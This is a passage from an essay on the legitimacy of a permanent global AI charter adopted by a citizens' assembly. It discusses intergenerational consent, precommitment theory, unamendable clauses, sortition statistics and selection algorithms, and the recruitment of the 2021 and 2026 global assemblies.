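He also considered the reply that later people are free as long as they can repeal what they inherit. He thought repeal was a poor substitute for expiry because the people cannot easily assemble, and because factions take over legislatures and bribery corrupts them. By this standard many entrenched rules are suspect, and the charter is far more so because it allows no repeal at all.

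In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied with mostly practical objections to constitutions and ordinary laws that expire. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age, would encourage factions, and might leave the country without a government before the next one was adopted. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

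Madison's objection on public debt was one of principle. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt incurred to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, so it is fair that they help to pay it, provided that they owe no more than they received. A supporter of the charter could argue on the same grounds that, if it prevents a catastrophe, later generations will gain far more from it than they lose. But unlike the charter, a debt ends once it is paid. Later generations might also find, by Madison's test, that the charter's burdens exceed its benefits, and they could do nothing about it.

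Madison's last argument is that society cannot do without tacit assent, meaning agreement inferred from the absence of open dissent. He reasoned that majority rule must have begun with a unanimous agreement, and that without tacit assent everyone who came of age would have to accept that agreement expressly before a majority could bind them. This seems right about constitutions that people can change, since leaving one alone for fifty years is some evidence that they accept it. Silence about an unchangeable charter is weaker evidence, because people may see no point in protesting. If they did protest, there would be no tacit assent to infer, but the charter would still stay in force.

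Madison wanted Congress to adopt Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors unjustly, though he had little hope that Congress would do so.

### Ulysses and the mast

Many writers defend constitutional limits as a way for a community to protect itself from its own bad decisions. They call this precommitment, or removing an option now because you expect to choose badly later. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes an early political use of the story, in which Spinoza argued that ministers who refuse a king's unlawful command are obeying the king's own permanent decrees.

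The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster did much to popularize the comparison with Ulysses in an earlier book, but he came to doubt that it fits whole societies. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears, and so constrained others as well as himself.

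Seip's remark fits a global assembly very well. Its members would bind not only themselves for life but also some eight billion other people and everyone born later. Ulysses had his crew untie him once the ship had passed the island, and in Spinoza's telling he thanked them for having followed his orders. The charter has no comparable point at which the danger is over and the restraint can be lifted, and people living under it in two hundred years would not have the same reason to be thankful, since they would not have ordered the restraint themselves.

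*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis defending constitutional precommitment, argues that the objection about binding others overlooks the fact that people often have no control over whether they are committed. People are indeed born into families and states that make claims on them, but the fact that someone can inherit a commitment does not explain why she should never be allowed to give it up.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be compatible with a convention that pre-empts their later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Holmes's answer. A group of people cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding, and it will achieve little if members can challenge that procedure at every meeting. By fixing the procedure, the founders enable later generations to act as a group.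 This is a good defence of rules about voting, including a rule for amending the charter, but it only justifies making such rules difficult to revise, not impossible. It does not support a permanent ban on a particular use of AI.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that Holmes had described something other than precommitment. A group that agrees on a procedure accepts whatever it produces, whereas Ulysses ruled out a particular act. Entrenched rights also rule out particular acts, but Waldron thinks the justification for tying Ulysses down rarely applies to a society. Mass panic passes quickly, so a compulsory delay before the final vote would deal with it. Good-faith disagreement lasts, and when people disagree this way, Waldron sees no reason to treat the founders' majority as the community's real opinion and a later majority as a lapse. He adds that Ulysses' crew carried out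 one precise instruction, while judges must use their own judgment to interpret abstract principles.

Suppose that sixty years after the assembly's 65 to 35 vote against letting AI systems command armed forces, 65 percent of the world's people decide, after a long and calm debate, that they want to allow it for defence. On Waldron's view, the first majority has no better claim to speak for humanity than the second. A defender of assemblies can answer that the members studied the evidence for weeks and the later public may not have. That would justify requiring later people to deliberate just as carefully before they change the clause, but not forbidding the change, since a new assembly could have the same preparation and sixty more years of evidence.

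Kis thinks precommitment can survive Waldron's criticism. He observes that the same objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. In a parliament, a few representatives may disagree with most citizens and are free to follow their own convictions. Kis also argues that people who don't expect to go mad can still have good reason to commit themselves, because they may believe that one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions.

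Even in Kis's version, whoever grants the power to tie and untie must keep adequate control over whoever holds it. An assembly could not do this because it disbands after the vote. AI systems enforcing the charter would have to apply a word like "command" to machines that nobody at the assembly had imagined. If they applied it badly, no remaining body would have the standing to correct them, and nobody would be accountable for how the charter was drafted.

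### Unamendable clauses

Constitutions that forbid some amendments seem to be an extreme case of what Waldron objects to. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai defends them in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He argues that the people hold the original power to make a constitution. They delegate a lesser power to amend it, usually to a parliament, and can limit that power. On his account, a parliament that amends away the core of a constitution exceeds its instructions, as a builder hired to renovate a house would by demolishing it.

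On this view, an unamendable clause restrains only the delegate. The people keep their original power and can replace the whole constitution, including that clause. The last article of Germany's Basic Law expressly allows this.

Roznai's theory therefore offers little support for letting an assembly make a permanent commitment. At best the assembly would be a delegate of the world's people, and a delegate cannot abolish the power of those who appointed it. The charter would abolish that power if AI systems blocked every attempt to replace it, even after a worldwide vote. Roznai also thinks an amendment procedure should face fewer limits the more widely it involves the people, which would imply that a global referendum should be able to override anything an assembly of a thousand people had declared untouchable.

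### Constitutions that began with exclusions

Landemore concedes that a text based on what users tell AI chatbots would have limited legitimacy, because the users might not represent humanity. But she notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion over time. By similar reasoning, an assembly with no members from future generations might gain its authority afterwards.

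Each correction required a procedure for making it. American women won a nationwide right to vote in 1920 through an amendment, using a procedure that men had written in 1787. In 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment empowering Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If it had taken effect, and if something as reliable as the charter's AI systems had enforced it, Congress and the states could not have abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, and few people would now cite the American Constitution as an example of legitimacy gained over time.

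Landemore's examples are also all constitutional traditions that lasted. She refers to those that "we now treat as legitimate", which are the ones people managed to correct. South Africans eventually replaced their 1983 constitution, which gave the Black majority no vote for parliament.

The only way to correct the exclusion of future people is to let them revise the text. Women who had been denied the vote could join an existing electorate, but someone born in 2090 can share in the authorship of a 2030 charter only if she has the power to change it, whether or not she uses that power. The sponsors might hold a vote every twenty years to reaffirm the permanent clauses, but it would only record opinion if a majority against the clauses had no effect.

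Landemore's point about early constitutions is a reason to let an imperfect group begin, as long as its decisions are not final. She does not use it to defend permanence, and in her own plan, slower and more inclusive deliberations could amend or replace the first draft.

### What permanence could protect

Tyrants can also use the power of repeal. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Enabling Act passed with the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment required, after the government had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The Parliamentary Council, which drafted the Basic Law, had this history in mind when it put some principles beyond amendment. Jefferson's complaints about faction and bribery weaken his own argument, because a repeal obtained by such means doesn't express the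 will of the living either.

Some bans also have to hold every single year. If the chance that a government lifts a ban is 1 percent a year, the ban survives a century with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If entrenchment cut the yearly chance of a lapse to 0.1 percent, the chance of a century without one would rise to about 0.90. Someone who thinks a single lapse could kill most of humanity may reasonably find even 0.90 too low. Jefferson's principle gives this view some support, because a tenant who has only the use of a property may not destroy it, and a generation that caused human extinction would leave no later generation to enjoy its freedom.

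The calculation leaves out the chance that the ban is a mistake, in which case the mistake would be permanent too. That chance seems small for a ban on building weapons capable of killing millions. It is much larger for the clause on commanding armed forces, so a good case for making the first clause permanent does little to support making the second permanent.

Declining to commit can also be irreversible. Suppose developers are about to release advanced systems that anyone can copy. If the assembly postpones its decision and the copies spread, nobody may ever be able to build the charter into them. Later generations would live with the result of a choice they had no part in, just as they would under the charter. Sometimes every option is irreversible, so Jefferson's principle cannot mean that the living must never do anything irreversible.

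In that example, though, the assembly could approve an amendable charter before the release and leave both futures open. It would have to choose between permanence and nothing only if an amendable charter would fail, perhaps because whoever captured the amendment procedure could disable every safeguard at once. Even then, the emergency would justify the act without giving the assembly any lasting authority, as with the unhurt survivors in Guerrero's plane crash.

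### Commitments that keep later choices open

Permanent rules differ in how much choice they would leave later people. A clause that forbade using AI to abolish elections or exterminate a population would rule out those acts and protect many other choices. A charter that prescribed a religion, an economic system or a final answer on which beings have rights would settle questions that later people may have better grounds to decide than we do.

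A rough test for a permanent ban is whether the forbidden act would remove more choices from later people than the ban does. Using a weapon that kills millions clearly would. The clause on armed forces is harder to judge. An army of obedient machines could let a small group rule without fear of mutiny, which is a reason to think the ban protects later people's choices. But a country left defenceless by the ban could lose its choices too, so two people who both wanted to preserve choices could vote on opposite sides.

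Waldron's worry about interpretation also applies to a permanent rule against tyranny, because the rule would give great power to whoever decided what counts as tyranny. The best candidate for permanence may be a narrow rule against making any other rule permanent. Someone born under it could complain that she never agreed to it, but she would lose only the power to take choices away from her own successors, so her complaint is weaker than the one she would have against a permanent ban on defensive weapons. An assembly could be a good place to find such a rule, although the argument for the rule would be equally good if someone else had proposed it.

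### Stand-ins for people not yet born

No lottery can select future people, but an assembly could ask some of its living members to speak for them. In the most developed attempt, Future Design, participants imagine that they have travelled to a year such as 2050 at their present age, and they advise people today from that viewpoint. Nakagawa (2024), in *Praxis of Future Design*, traces the method to work by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo at Osaka University in 2012. Saijo (2022), in *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies*, says the Iroquois inspired it. By his account, they made important decisions while imagining themselves as people living seven generations later.

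In the first laboratory experiment, groups of three acted as successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between $36 and $27 and agree on how to split the money. If it took the $36, both amounts fell by $9 for the next group. If every group did so, the fourth would choose between $9 and nothing. Only 7 of 25 groups (28 percent) took the smaller sum. In other sessions, the researchers picked one of the three members at random to negotiate on behalf of future generations, and 21 of 35 groups (60 percent) took the smaller sum. The difference is large, but the groups were not independent trials, because earlier choices affected the amounts available to later groups in the same chain.

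In later versions, even more groups chose the smaller sum. In Bangladesh, 85 percent did so when all three members took the future role. In Nepal, the researchers instead asked groups to leave present and future generations the reasons for their decision, and 85 percent again chose the smaller sum. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a single-player version in which the selfish option imposed an irreversible cost on those who came later. Taking their perspective again made people more willing to sacrifice.

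Saijo reports that two other methods hardly worked in experiments: giving extra votes on behalf of children, and asking people to choose as if they did not know their own place in society. The effect of imaginary future people differed greatly between urban and rural Bangladesh.

Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, has used the method for real decisions. When residents helped draft a vision for 2060, those speaking for the present asked for things like free medical care for children, while those speaking for the future proposed a transport system and parks based on a story by Kenji Miyazawa, a writer who used to climb the local mountain. At a later workshop on the town's ageing water system, residents proposed paying more, and the town raised its water rates by 6 percent from 2018 with almost no opposition, according to Saijo. The mayor then set up a Future Strategy Office.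 In the town plan that followed, 83 percent of the proposals came from people speaking for the future.

Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making*, studied three sessions in Yahaba in early 2017. The organisers mailed 1,000 randomly chosen residents an invitation to take part for pay and took the first 26 who accepted, 18 of them women. Four groups discussed public housing or public facilities in 2050. They spoke as themselves in the first session and as citizens of 2050 in the second, wearing festival coats to remind them of the role. In the third they chose their own standpoint, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation.

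On a five-point scale, average agreement that people today are responsible for the problems discussed rose from 3.25 after the second session to 4.00 after the third. Average agreement that Yahaba would be comfortable to live in by 2050 rose from 3.72 after the first session to 4.22 after the last. Only 20 participants answered the final questionnaire. There was also no comparison group that met three times without playing the future role, so some of the change may have come from talking about the town for longer.

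Officials can also play the role. Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, ran five sessions with 15 employees of the water bureau in Suita, a city of about 370,000. After taking the standpoint of 2050, the employees described a different future water system and proposed different measures, with more attention to how households use water.

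These results suggest that the exercise makes people more generous towards those who come later, which is a good reason to include it in any assembly whose decisions will last. But it doesn't give participants authority over future generations. The imaginary citizens of 2050 are present-day residents guessing what others will want, and the real citizens of 2050 can't instruct or dismiss them. Saijo acknowledges the related criticism that, even within one town, only a small share of residents can take part, and he is considering whether a whole municipality could do the exercise. Yahaba's decision on water rates also wasn't permanent, since residents can lower the rates again.

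The 2017 sessions also give a slight hint of what such proxies might think of a permanent charter. Participants rated how important it was for a policy to leave room for future people to make their own decisions. The ten who agreed that they had thought from both standpoints rated this as more important than the six who had done so least. The groups are tiny, but the difference suggests that people who take future people's side seriously may be reluctant to decide everything for them.

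## Whether a hundred or a thousand people can represent the world

A lottery could in principle select anyone alive, but not people who are not yet born. The sponsors of a global charter for AI systems would probably claim that the assembly reached roughly the verdict that all 8.2 billion living people would have reached in its place. The error that chance could introduce into that claim is easy to calculate, but the error that the organisers' methods could introduce is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of everyone in the world to draw names from.

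### What luck does to a sample

In the simplest case, everybody in the world has the same chance of selection and everybody selected turns up. Statisticians call this a simple random sample. If a share $p$ of the world holds some opinion and organisers draw $n$ people, then in about 95 percent of draws the share in the sample will be within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of $p$. At an even split, this margin is 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 points for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many people.

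Population size affects the accuracy of a random sample only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the population. A random hundred people would represent humanity about as accurately as a random hundred Portuguese would represent Portugal. The objection that a hundred people are too tiny a fraction of the world is therefore misplaced, although a hundred is a small sample for any large population.

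How much this matters depends on how divided people are. Suppose that 48 percent of the world favours the charter, so that a worldwide vote would reject it. The chance that at least 51 of 100 members favour it anyway is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.48^{k}\,0.52^{100-k} \approx 0.31.$$

If 48 percent of the world's people supported a permanent commitment and the rest opposed it, a randomly selected assembly of 1,000 deciding by bare majority would have about a 10 percent chance of adopting it. Organisers would need roughly 1,650 members to bring that chance below 5 percent. With 100 members, it would be nearly a third.

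Raising the required majority is cheaper than adding members. If the charter needed 67 votes out of 100, the chance of adopting it against the wishes of 52 percent of the world would fall to about 1 in 10,000. But a charter with 60 percent support would fail about nine times in ten. Wrongly rejecting a permanent commitment is usually a better risk than wrongly adopting one, because a later assembly can reverse only the rejection.

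Luck can also leave people out altogether. A group that makes up a share $q$ of humanity is missing from a sample of $n$ people with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a group of 1 percent, which is 82 million people, and a sample of 100, this is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

In another 37 percent of samples of 100, the group has exactly one member, who would have to stand for all 82 million. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten members and would almost never miss the group entirely. Ten people are enough to voice the group's concerns but too few to measure its opinion, because the margin of error on a sample of ten is 31 percentage points. For a group of eight million, an assembly of 1,000 again has about a 37 percent chance of including no members.

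These figures describe the opinions members hold before they deliberate. Once members have talked to one another, their votes are no longer independent, and the assembly provides less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the number of people in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group. If a hundred members deliberate in fives and the correlation is 0.2, their votes provide as much information as those of about 56 independent people, and the margin grows from 10 points to 13. One persuasive speaker who addressed everybody could widen it further. Organisers could find out how much a result depends on such chance influences by putting the same question to several separate assemblies, but the organisers of the two worldwide assemblies held so far did not do this.

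### Quotas and the chance of selection

Real assemblies draw their members from volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2 to 5 percent. Some groups, such as university graduates, accept invitations more often than others. Stratified selection corrects for this with quotas, but the quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 600 of 1,000 volunteers are graduates, while graduates are 30 percent of the population. To fill 100 seats in proportion to the population, organisers must pick 30 of the 600 graduates and 70 of the 400 others. Each graduate who volunteers then has a 5 percent chance of a seat, and each of the other volunteers has a 17.5 percent chance.

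*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that using quotas to correct a skew among volunteers makes it mathematically impossible to give them all exactly equal chances of selection. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a lottery confers authority because it gives everyone the same chance. Designers can only make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

The task is hard because the quotas apply to several traits at once. A program called LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation in Britain used for years, filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers whose selection seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, an equal chance would have been 6.4 percent. Flanigan and colleagues ran LEGACY 10,000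 times on that pool to find the volunteer it chose least often, then used a second set of runs to estimate that person's chance at no more than 0.03 percent. The people it nearly always left out had many traits that were common among the volunteers, so their combination of traits probably put them at a disadvantage whoever else volunteered.

Their replacement, LEXIMIN, sets each volunteer's chance of a seat before the draw. It builds a collection of panels that satisfy every quota and gives each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take too long, so the program adds panels one at a time, choosing whichever would improve fairness most, and stops when no further panel would help. A single random draw then picks one panel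 from the collection. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 percent. Across ten real assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of an equal share. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped turn the collection into 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number in public, and each volunteer could look up how many of the thousand panels included them.

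LEXIMIN has its own weaknesses, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). It draws from relatively few possible panels, so some volunteers may be almost certain to serve together and others may have no chance of doing so. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that people can also cheat by lying about their traits, which can bring their chance of selection close to certainty as the pool grows.

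De Azevedo and Gölz's own program, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel the same probability. In effect, it draws a hundred names at random and redraws until the list meets every quota. Actually doing this would take far too long, so the program uses a shortcut to count the valid panels and samples from them. They tried it on 86 real lotteries and got panels for 78. The volunteers' chances were less equal than under LEXIMIN but more equal than under LEGACY. The average Gini coefficient, which is zero when all chances are equal, was 0.48 for MAXENTROPY, 0.44 for LEXIMIN and 0.51 for LEGACY. Under certain assumptions, no program can resist lying better than MAXENTROPY.

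The researchers also removed one category of quotas, such as age, and checked whether the panels still matched the population on it. MAXENTROPY's panels matched more often than LEXIMIN's. This is reassuring about traits that nobody thought to set a quota for, although it can't help if the volunteers themselves are unusual in those traits. An assembly with permanent authority would give people far more reason to lie about themselves than any assembly has so far, so its organisers should probably accept somewhat less equal chances of selection in return for protection against such lies.

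Quotas do little to reduce the risk that an assembly is unrepresentative by chance. If half the world lived in countries where 70 percent favoured the charter, and the other half in countries where 26 percent did, overall support would be 48 percent. An assembly of 100 random people would still have a 31 percent chance of containing a majority in favour. Reserving 50 seats for each half would lower that only to 29 percent, even though the two halves disagree sharply. Quotas are more useful for correcting differences between volunteers and everyone else, but only for the traits that organisers measure.

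Other recent research deals with the steps before and after this draw. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, consider how to choose replacements for members who leave. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) is about how to choose the towns from which to invite people, and tests its methods on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. German municipalities keep population registers, so organisers can draw residents of a chosen town from its list. The global assemblies also drew places first, but most of those places had no list the organisers could use.

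### How organisers filled a hundred seats in 2021

The Global Assembly on climate had to find 100 members during a pandemic. According to its page *The Core Assembly*, the organisers drew 100 points on the globe on 24 June 2021. They used NASA population density data, so points were more likely to land in crowded districts. They also capped the number of points per country, published the code and streamed a draw online.

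*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation of the assembly, lists where the points fell. China and India had 18 each, the United States five, and Indonesia four. Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria had three each, and Bangladesh, Russia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had two each. Another 38 countries and territories, from Ethiopia to Singapore, had one each. By the list's population figures, these 49 places held about 78 percent of the world's people, so more than a fifth lived in a country with no member.

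Japan and Mexico were among the countries with no participants, although each has more than 120 million people. This was chance, since a country of that size is missing from about a fifth of random samples of 100 people. The draw also missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

The organisers then looked for a "community host" near each point, a trusted local organisation such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. They advertised, asked their professional contacts and made cold calls. Each host was supposed to find four to six willing people within 200 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, an area larger than South Korea, so the host had a great deal of choice about whom to recruit even if the point was perfectly random.

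The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* told hosts to approach people in the street or knock on doors, and to find equal numbers of men and women of varied ages, incomes and opinions on climate. The organisers chose these methods because recruiting by telephone or post would have favoured people with a mobile phone or a formal address. Each host received $3,500 and passed $700 of it to the member. Together the hosts put forward 675 candidates.

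The final draw took place on 27 September, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. Software picked one candidate from each point so that the hundred together matched targets for the world's population. Curato and colleagues compare the targets with the result:

| Trait | World target (%) | Members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6 | 50 |
| Male | 50.4 | 49 |
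| Other or non-binary | no target | 1 |
| Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| 25 to 39 | 30.1 | 31 |
| 40 to 59 | 31.1 | 32 |
| 60 and over | 18.1 | 17 |
| No schooling, or left school before 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Left school between 12 and 19 | 51.5 | 47 |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16.0 | 21 |
| Thinks climate change is a global crisis | 58.9 | 60 |
| Does not think so | 33.1 | 32 |
| Does not know | 8.0 | 8 |

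The fit is very good, and the largest gap is the five extra members who stayed in education until at least age 20. UNA-UK adds that 70 percent of the members lived on $10 a day or less, which must be rare among people who address a United Nations climate summit. According to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end, after 68 hours of meetings over about eleven weeks.

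Recruitment between the map and the final draw is less reassuring. Curato and colleagues interviewed members and hosts, and found that some hosts had not recruited strangers at all. Lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors in many places. Some hosts were based far from their point, and others worked in thinly populated areas or amid armed conflict. Hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to approach random people about a political event. A host from a Latin American city thought recruiting in the street was too dangerous, and said hosts there had to rely on relatives and other people they knew.

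The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member so that hosts could not recruit friends. But some members had met their hosts in language courses or worked with them in civil society groups, and some called them friends. The evaluators give no count, and they deliberately interviewed people from disadvantaged backgrounds, so it is unknown how many of the hundred seats were affected. The evaluators had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since one of them, Curato, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

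Curato and colleagues offer two readings of their finding. On the first, recruiting through personal networks favours people who already have connections to charities and campaign groups, and so violates the fairness that a lottery is supposed to provide. On the second, the fault lies with the designers, who imagined an impersonal procedure that is impossible in a village where everybody knows everybody. The second reading is a good reason not to blame the hosts. It doesn't rescue the statistics, because a person's chance of a seat was the product of three probabilities:

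$$P(\text{seat}) = P(\text{point lands nearby}) \times P(\text{host lists you}) \times P(\text{draw picks you}).$$

The organisers knew the odds in the first lottery and could calculate those in the last. Nobody knows the probability of being recruited in the middle step, but it must have been practically zero for most people, because they did not know the host and never met anyone recruiting. The margins of error at the start of this section assume that all three probabilities are known. Even a perfect LEXIMIN would equalise only the odds in the last lottery, among the 675 people the hosts had already found.

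Equality by Lot (2021), a blog that favours sortition, described the selection at the time as a mixture of "allotment and co-optation". Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the result as "a globally descriptive sample". Both descriptions are accurate, since the members resembled the world on the listed traits and many were on the list partly because somebody had chosen them. The facilitation guide claims little on the basis of this resemblance, saying that members "represented only themselves" while collectively approximating a sample of humanity.

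### The tilt of the 2026 assembly

A second worldwide assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's page *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers again drew points from NASA data, but they required at least 60 countries, set a maximum for each country and each UN region, and gave the countries most vulnerable to climate change slightly more than their share. Hosts then looked for five to ten candidates at each point, and in January 2026 a second algorithm chose one from each, 105 in all, balancing gender, age, education and other traits. In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which helped launch the assembly, described the tilt as "a slight favour to the Global South".

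The changes address a real complaint about the 2021 draw. Curato and colleagues had recommended making sure that the places worst affected by climate change had members, and requiring a minimum number of countries makes membership depend less on which locations happen to be drawn. But giving seats to more small countries leaves fewer for large ones. Allocating seats by population would give China and India about 38 of the 105. If 58 other countries then received one seat each, only nine would be left to bring the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and every other large country up to its share.

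Pollsters also interview extra people from small groups, but they then give each of those answers less weight so that the totals still describe the whole population. An assembly normally gives each member one full vote. If a fifth of humanity lives in vulnerable places and 68 percent of them want some measure, against 43 percent of everybody else, overall support is 48 percent. But if people from the vulnerable places hold 30 percent of the seats, expected support in the assembly is 50.5 percent. The organisers would have produced a majority through the allocation of seats, before anyone had heard any evidence.

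Wilson reports that each of the assembly's 22 recommendations in 2026 passed with at least 85 percent support. Neither luck nor such a slight overrepresentation could produce majorities that large, but the overrepresentation could decide a closely divided question.

There is still a decent case for giving a larger say to those with the most at stake. Many people think they deserve it, and Loughborough University (2026) publicised research under the title *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected have a bigger say*. But an assembly built this way can no longer claim to mirror humanity, and its organisers have to defend their judgment about who is most affected. That judgment is fairly easy for climate change, where the exposed coasts and drylands are known, but it would be much harder for a charter on AI.

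A group called WCA has drafted a different way to allocate seats. It would divide the world into 171 regions of 38 to 40 million people, ignoring national borders where necessary, and take one member from each. Regions of equal size would prevent anything like the gap over Japan and Mexico. The draft needs more work, since 171 regions of that size hold at most 6.8 billion people, which is less than the world's population. Any assembly this small is also limited because one person cannot reflect the disagreements among 40 million.

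### What more members would repair

The organisers in 2021 hoped to draw 1,000 points in future, and Mehr Demokratie's *Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet* described a plan for 300 members at the next assembly. Only 105 met in 2026. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that a smaller group has better conversations. This seems only partly right, because most of the talking in 2021 took place in groups of four to six, and a larger assembly would have had more of these groups. Agreeing on a single text would be harder with a thousand people. Grants to hosts would also rise from $350,000 to $3.5 million at 2021 rates, but that is a small sum for a decision about the whole world's future.

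A thousand members would cut the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. An assembly of that size would almost never leave out a group of 80 million people, and it would leave out few large countries. Some of the problems with hosts would also shrink, because individual biases, such as one host favouring farmers and another favouring students, tend to cancel out as the number of hosts grows.

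The hosts' biases do not cancel out if the hosts have something in common. Nearly all the hosts in 2021 were civic organisations that had agreed to work on a climate assembly, and some came through the organisers' own contacts. If people close to such organisations trust international cooperation more than their neighbours do, then even a thousand hosts would recruit unusually trusting members. The organisers set no quota for trust in international bodies, though such trust could well affect how someone votes on a worldwide charter. It might also partly explain why members in 2021 voiced a fairly narrow range of views, although the experts they heard are another likely cause.

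Refusals work in the same way, and a larger sample can make them worse. Suppose again that 48 percent of the world favours the charter, and that 4 percent of supporters accept an invitation but only 3.5 percent of opponents do. The share of supporters among the volunteers is then

$$\frac{0.48 \times 0.04}{0.48 \times 0.04 + 0.52 \times 0.035} \approx 0.513.$$

If no quota corrects for the difference, an assembly of 100 drawn from these volunteers has a 57 percent chance of a majority for the charter. An assembly of 1,000 has a 79 percent chance, because a larger sample more accurately reflects the opinion of the volunteers, who are not representative of the world.

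A quota for opinions can help make an assembly representative. The 2021 organisers set one for views on climate change, and although some hosts struggled to find people who doubted the crisis, the members matched the target to within about one percentage point. An AI assembly could do the same with views on AI if someone had first surveyed opinion worldwide. Its organisers would still have to guess which opinions mattered, and two people who both call AI dangerous may disagree completely about who should control it.

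In some places, organisers could not fill seats properly however large the assembly. No independent host could recruit freely in North Korea, and in a war zone a host could recruit only people who have not fled. In less closed but still repressive states, a host can usually find someone, but the person who agrees may be unusually brave or loyal to the government, and may speak carefully on a recorded call. An assembly with ten times as many people from the same places would give such members the same share of the votes.

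If a share $u$ of humanity had no real chance of selection, and a share $s$ of the assembly votes yes, then even if the assembly perfectly represents everyone else, worldwide support could be anywhere from $(1-u)s$ to $(1-u)s+u$. If 65 percent of the assembly votes for the charter and a fifth of humanity was out of reach, true support is between 52 and 72 percent, which is still a majority. If more than about 23 percent were out of reach, true support could be below half. With an 85 percent vote, that could happen only if more than about 41 percent were out of reach, which is another good argument for requiring a large majority.

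The same calculation gives a much wider range once it includes people who would decline an invitation, because their views are also unknown. At a 5 percent response rate, they are 95 percent of the population, so the 65 percent vote is compatible with true support anywhere from 3 to 98 percent. The extremes are implausible, but the sample cannot rule them out. To narrow the range, the organisers have to assume that people who decline would have voted much like people of the same age, sex and education who accept.

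A report by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global assemblies, concludes that none of the difficulties, including selection, "appear insurmountable". This view is reasonable for an assembly that only advises. Governments routinely act on imperfect samples, and opinion polls with very low response rates often come close to election results. But pollsters have learned which corrections work by comparing their forecasts with elections, and there has never been a worldwide vote to check a sample of humanity against. Such a vote on the charter would be the most direct way to find out whether the assembly had judged the world's opinion correctly.

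## Who controlled the question, the evidence and the language in the global assemblies

Even a perfectly representative assembly could reach a different verdict if its organisers changed the question, the speakers or the translation. In the two worldwide assemblies held so far, people other than the members made most of those choices.

### How the 2021 assembly worked

The 2021 Global Assembly met on Zoom twenty times between 7 October and 18 December. Twelve meetings were for breakout groups of four to six members, each with a facilitator, a notetaker and any translators or community hosts the members needed. The other eight were Saturday plenaries, although members spent much of those in small groups too. A staff of more than fifty ran the sessions from plans that fixed each activity's aim and timing, and often the facilitator's exact words, according to the Global Assembly's facilitation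 guide.

The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* describes a tight timetable. Members spent two weeks learning about climate change and biodiversity and ten days producing the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. They approved it on 30 October, 23 days after their first meeting. COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, opened the next day. Members followed the conference online in November, revised the Declaration in December and approved the final version on the last day.

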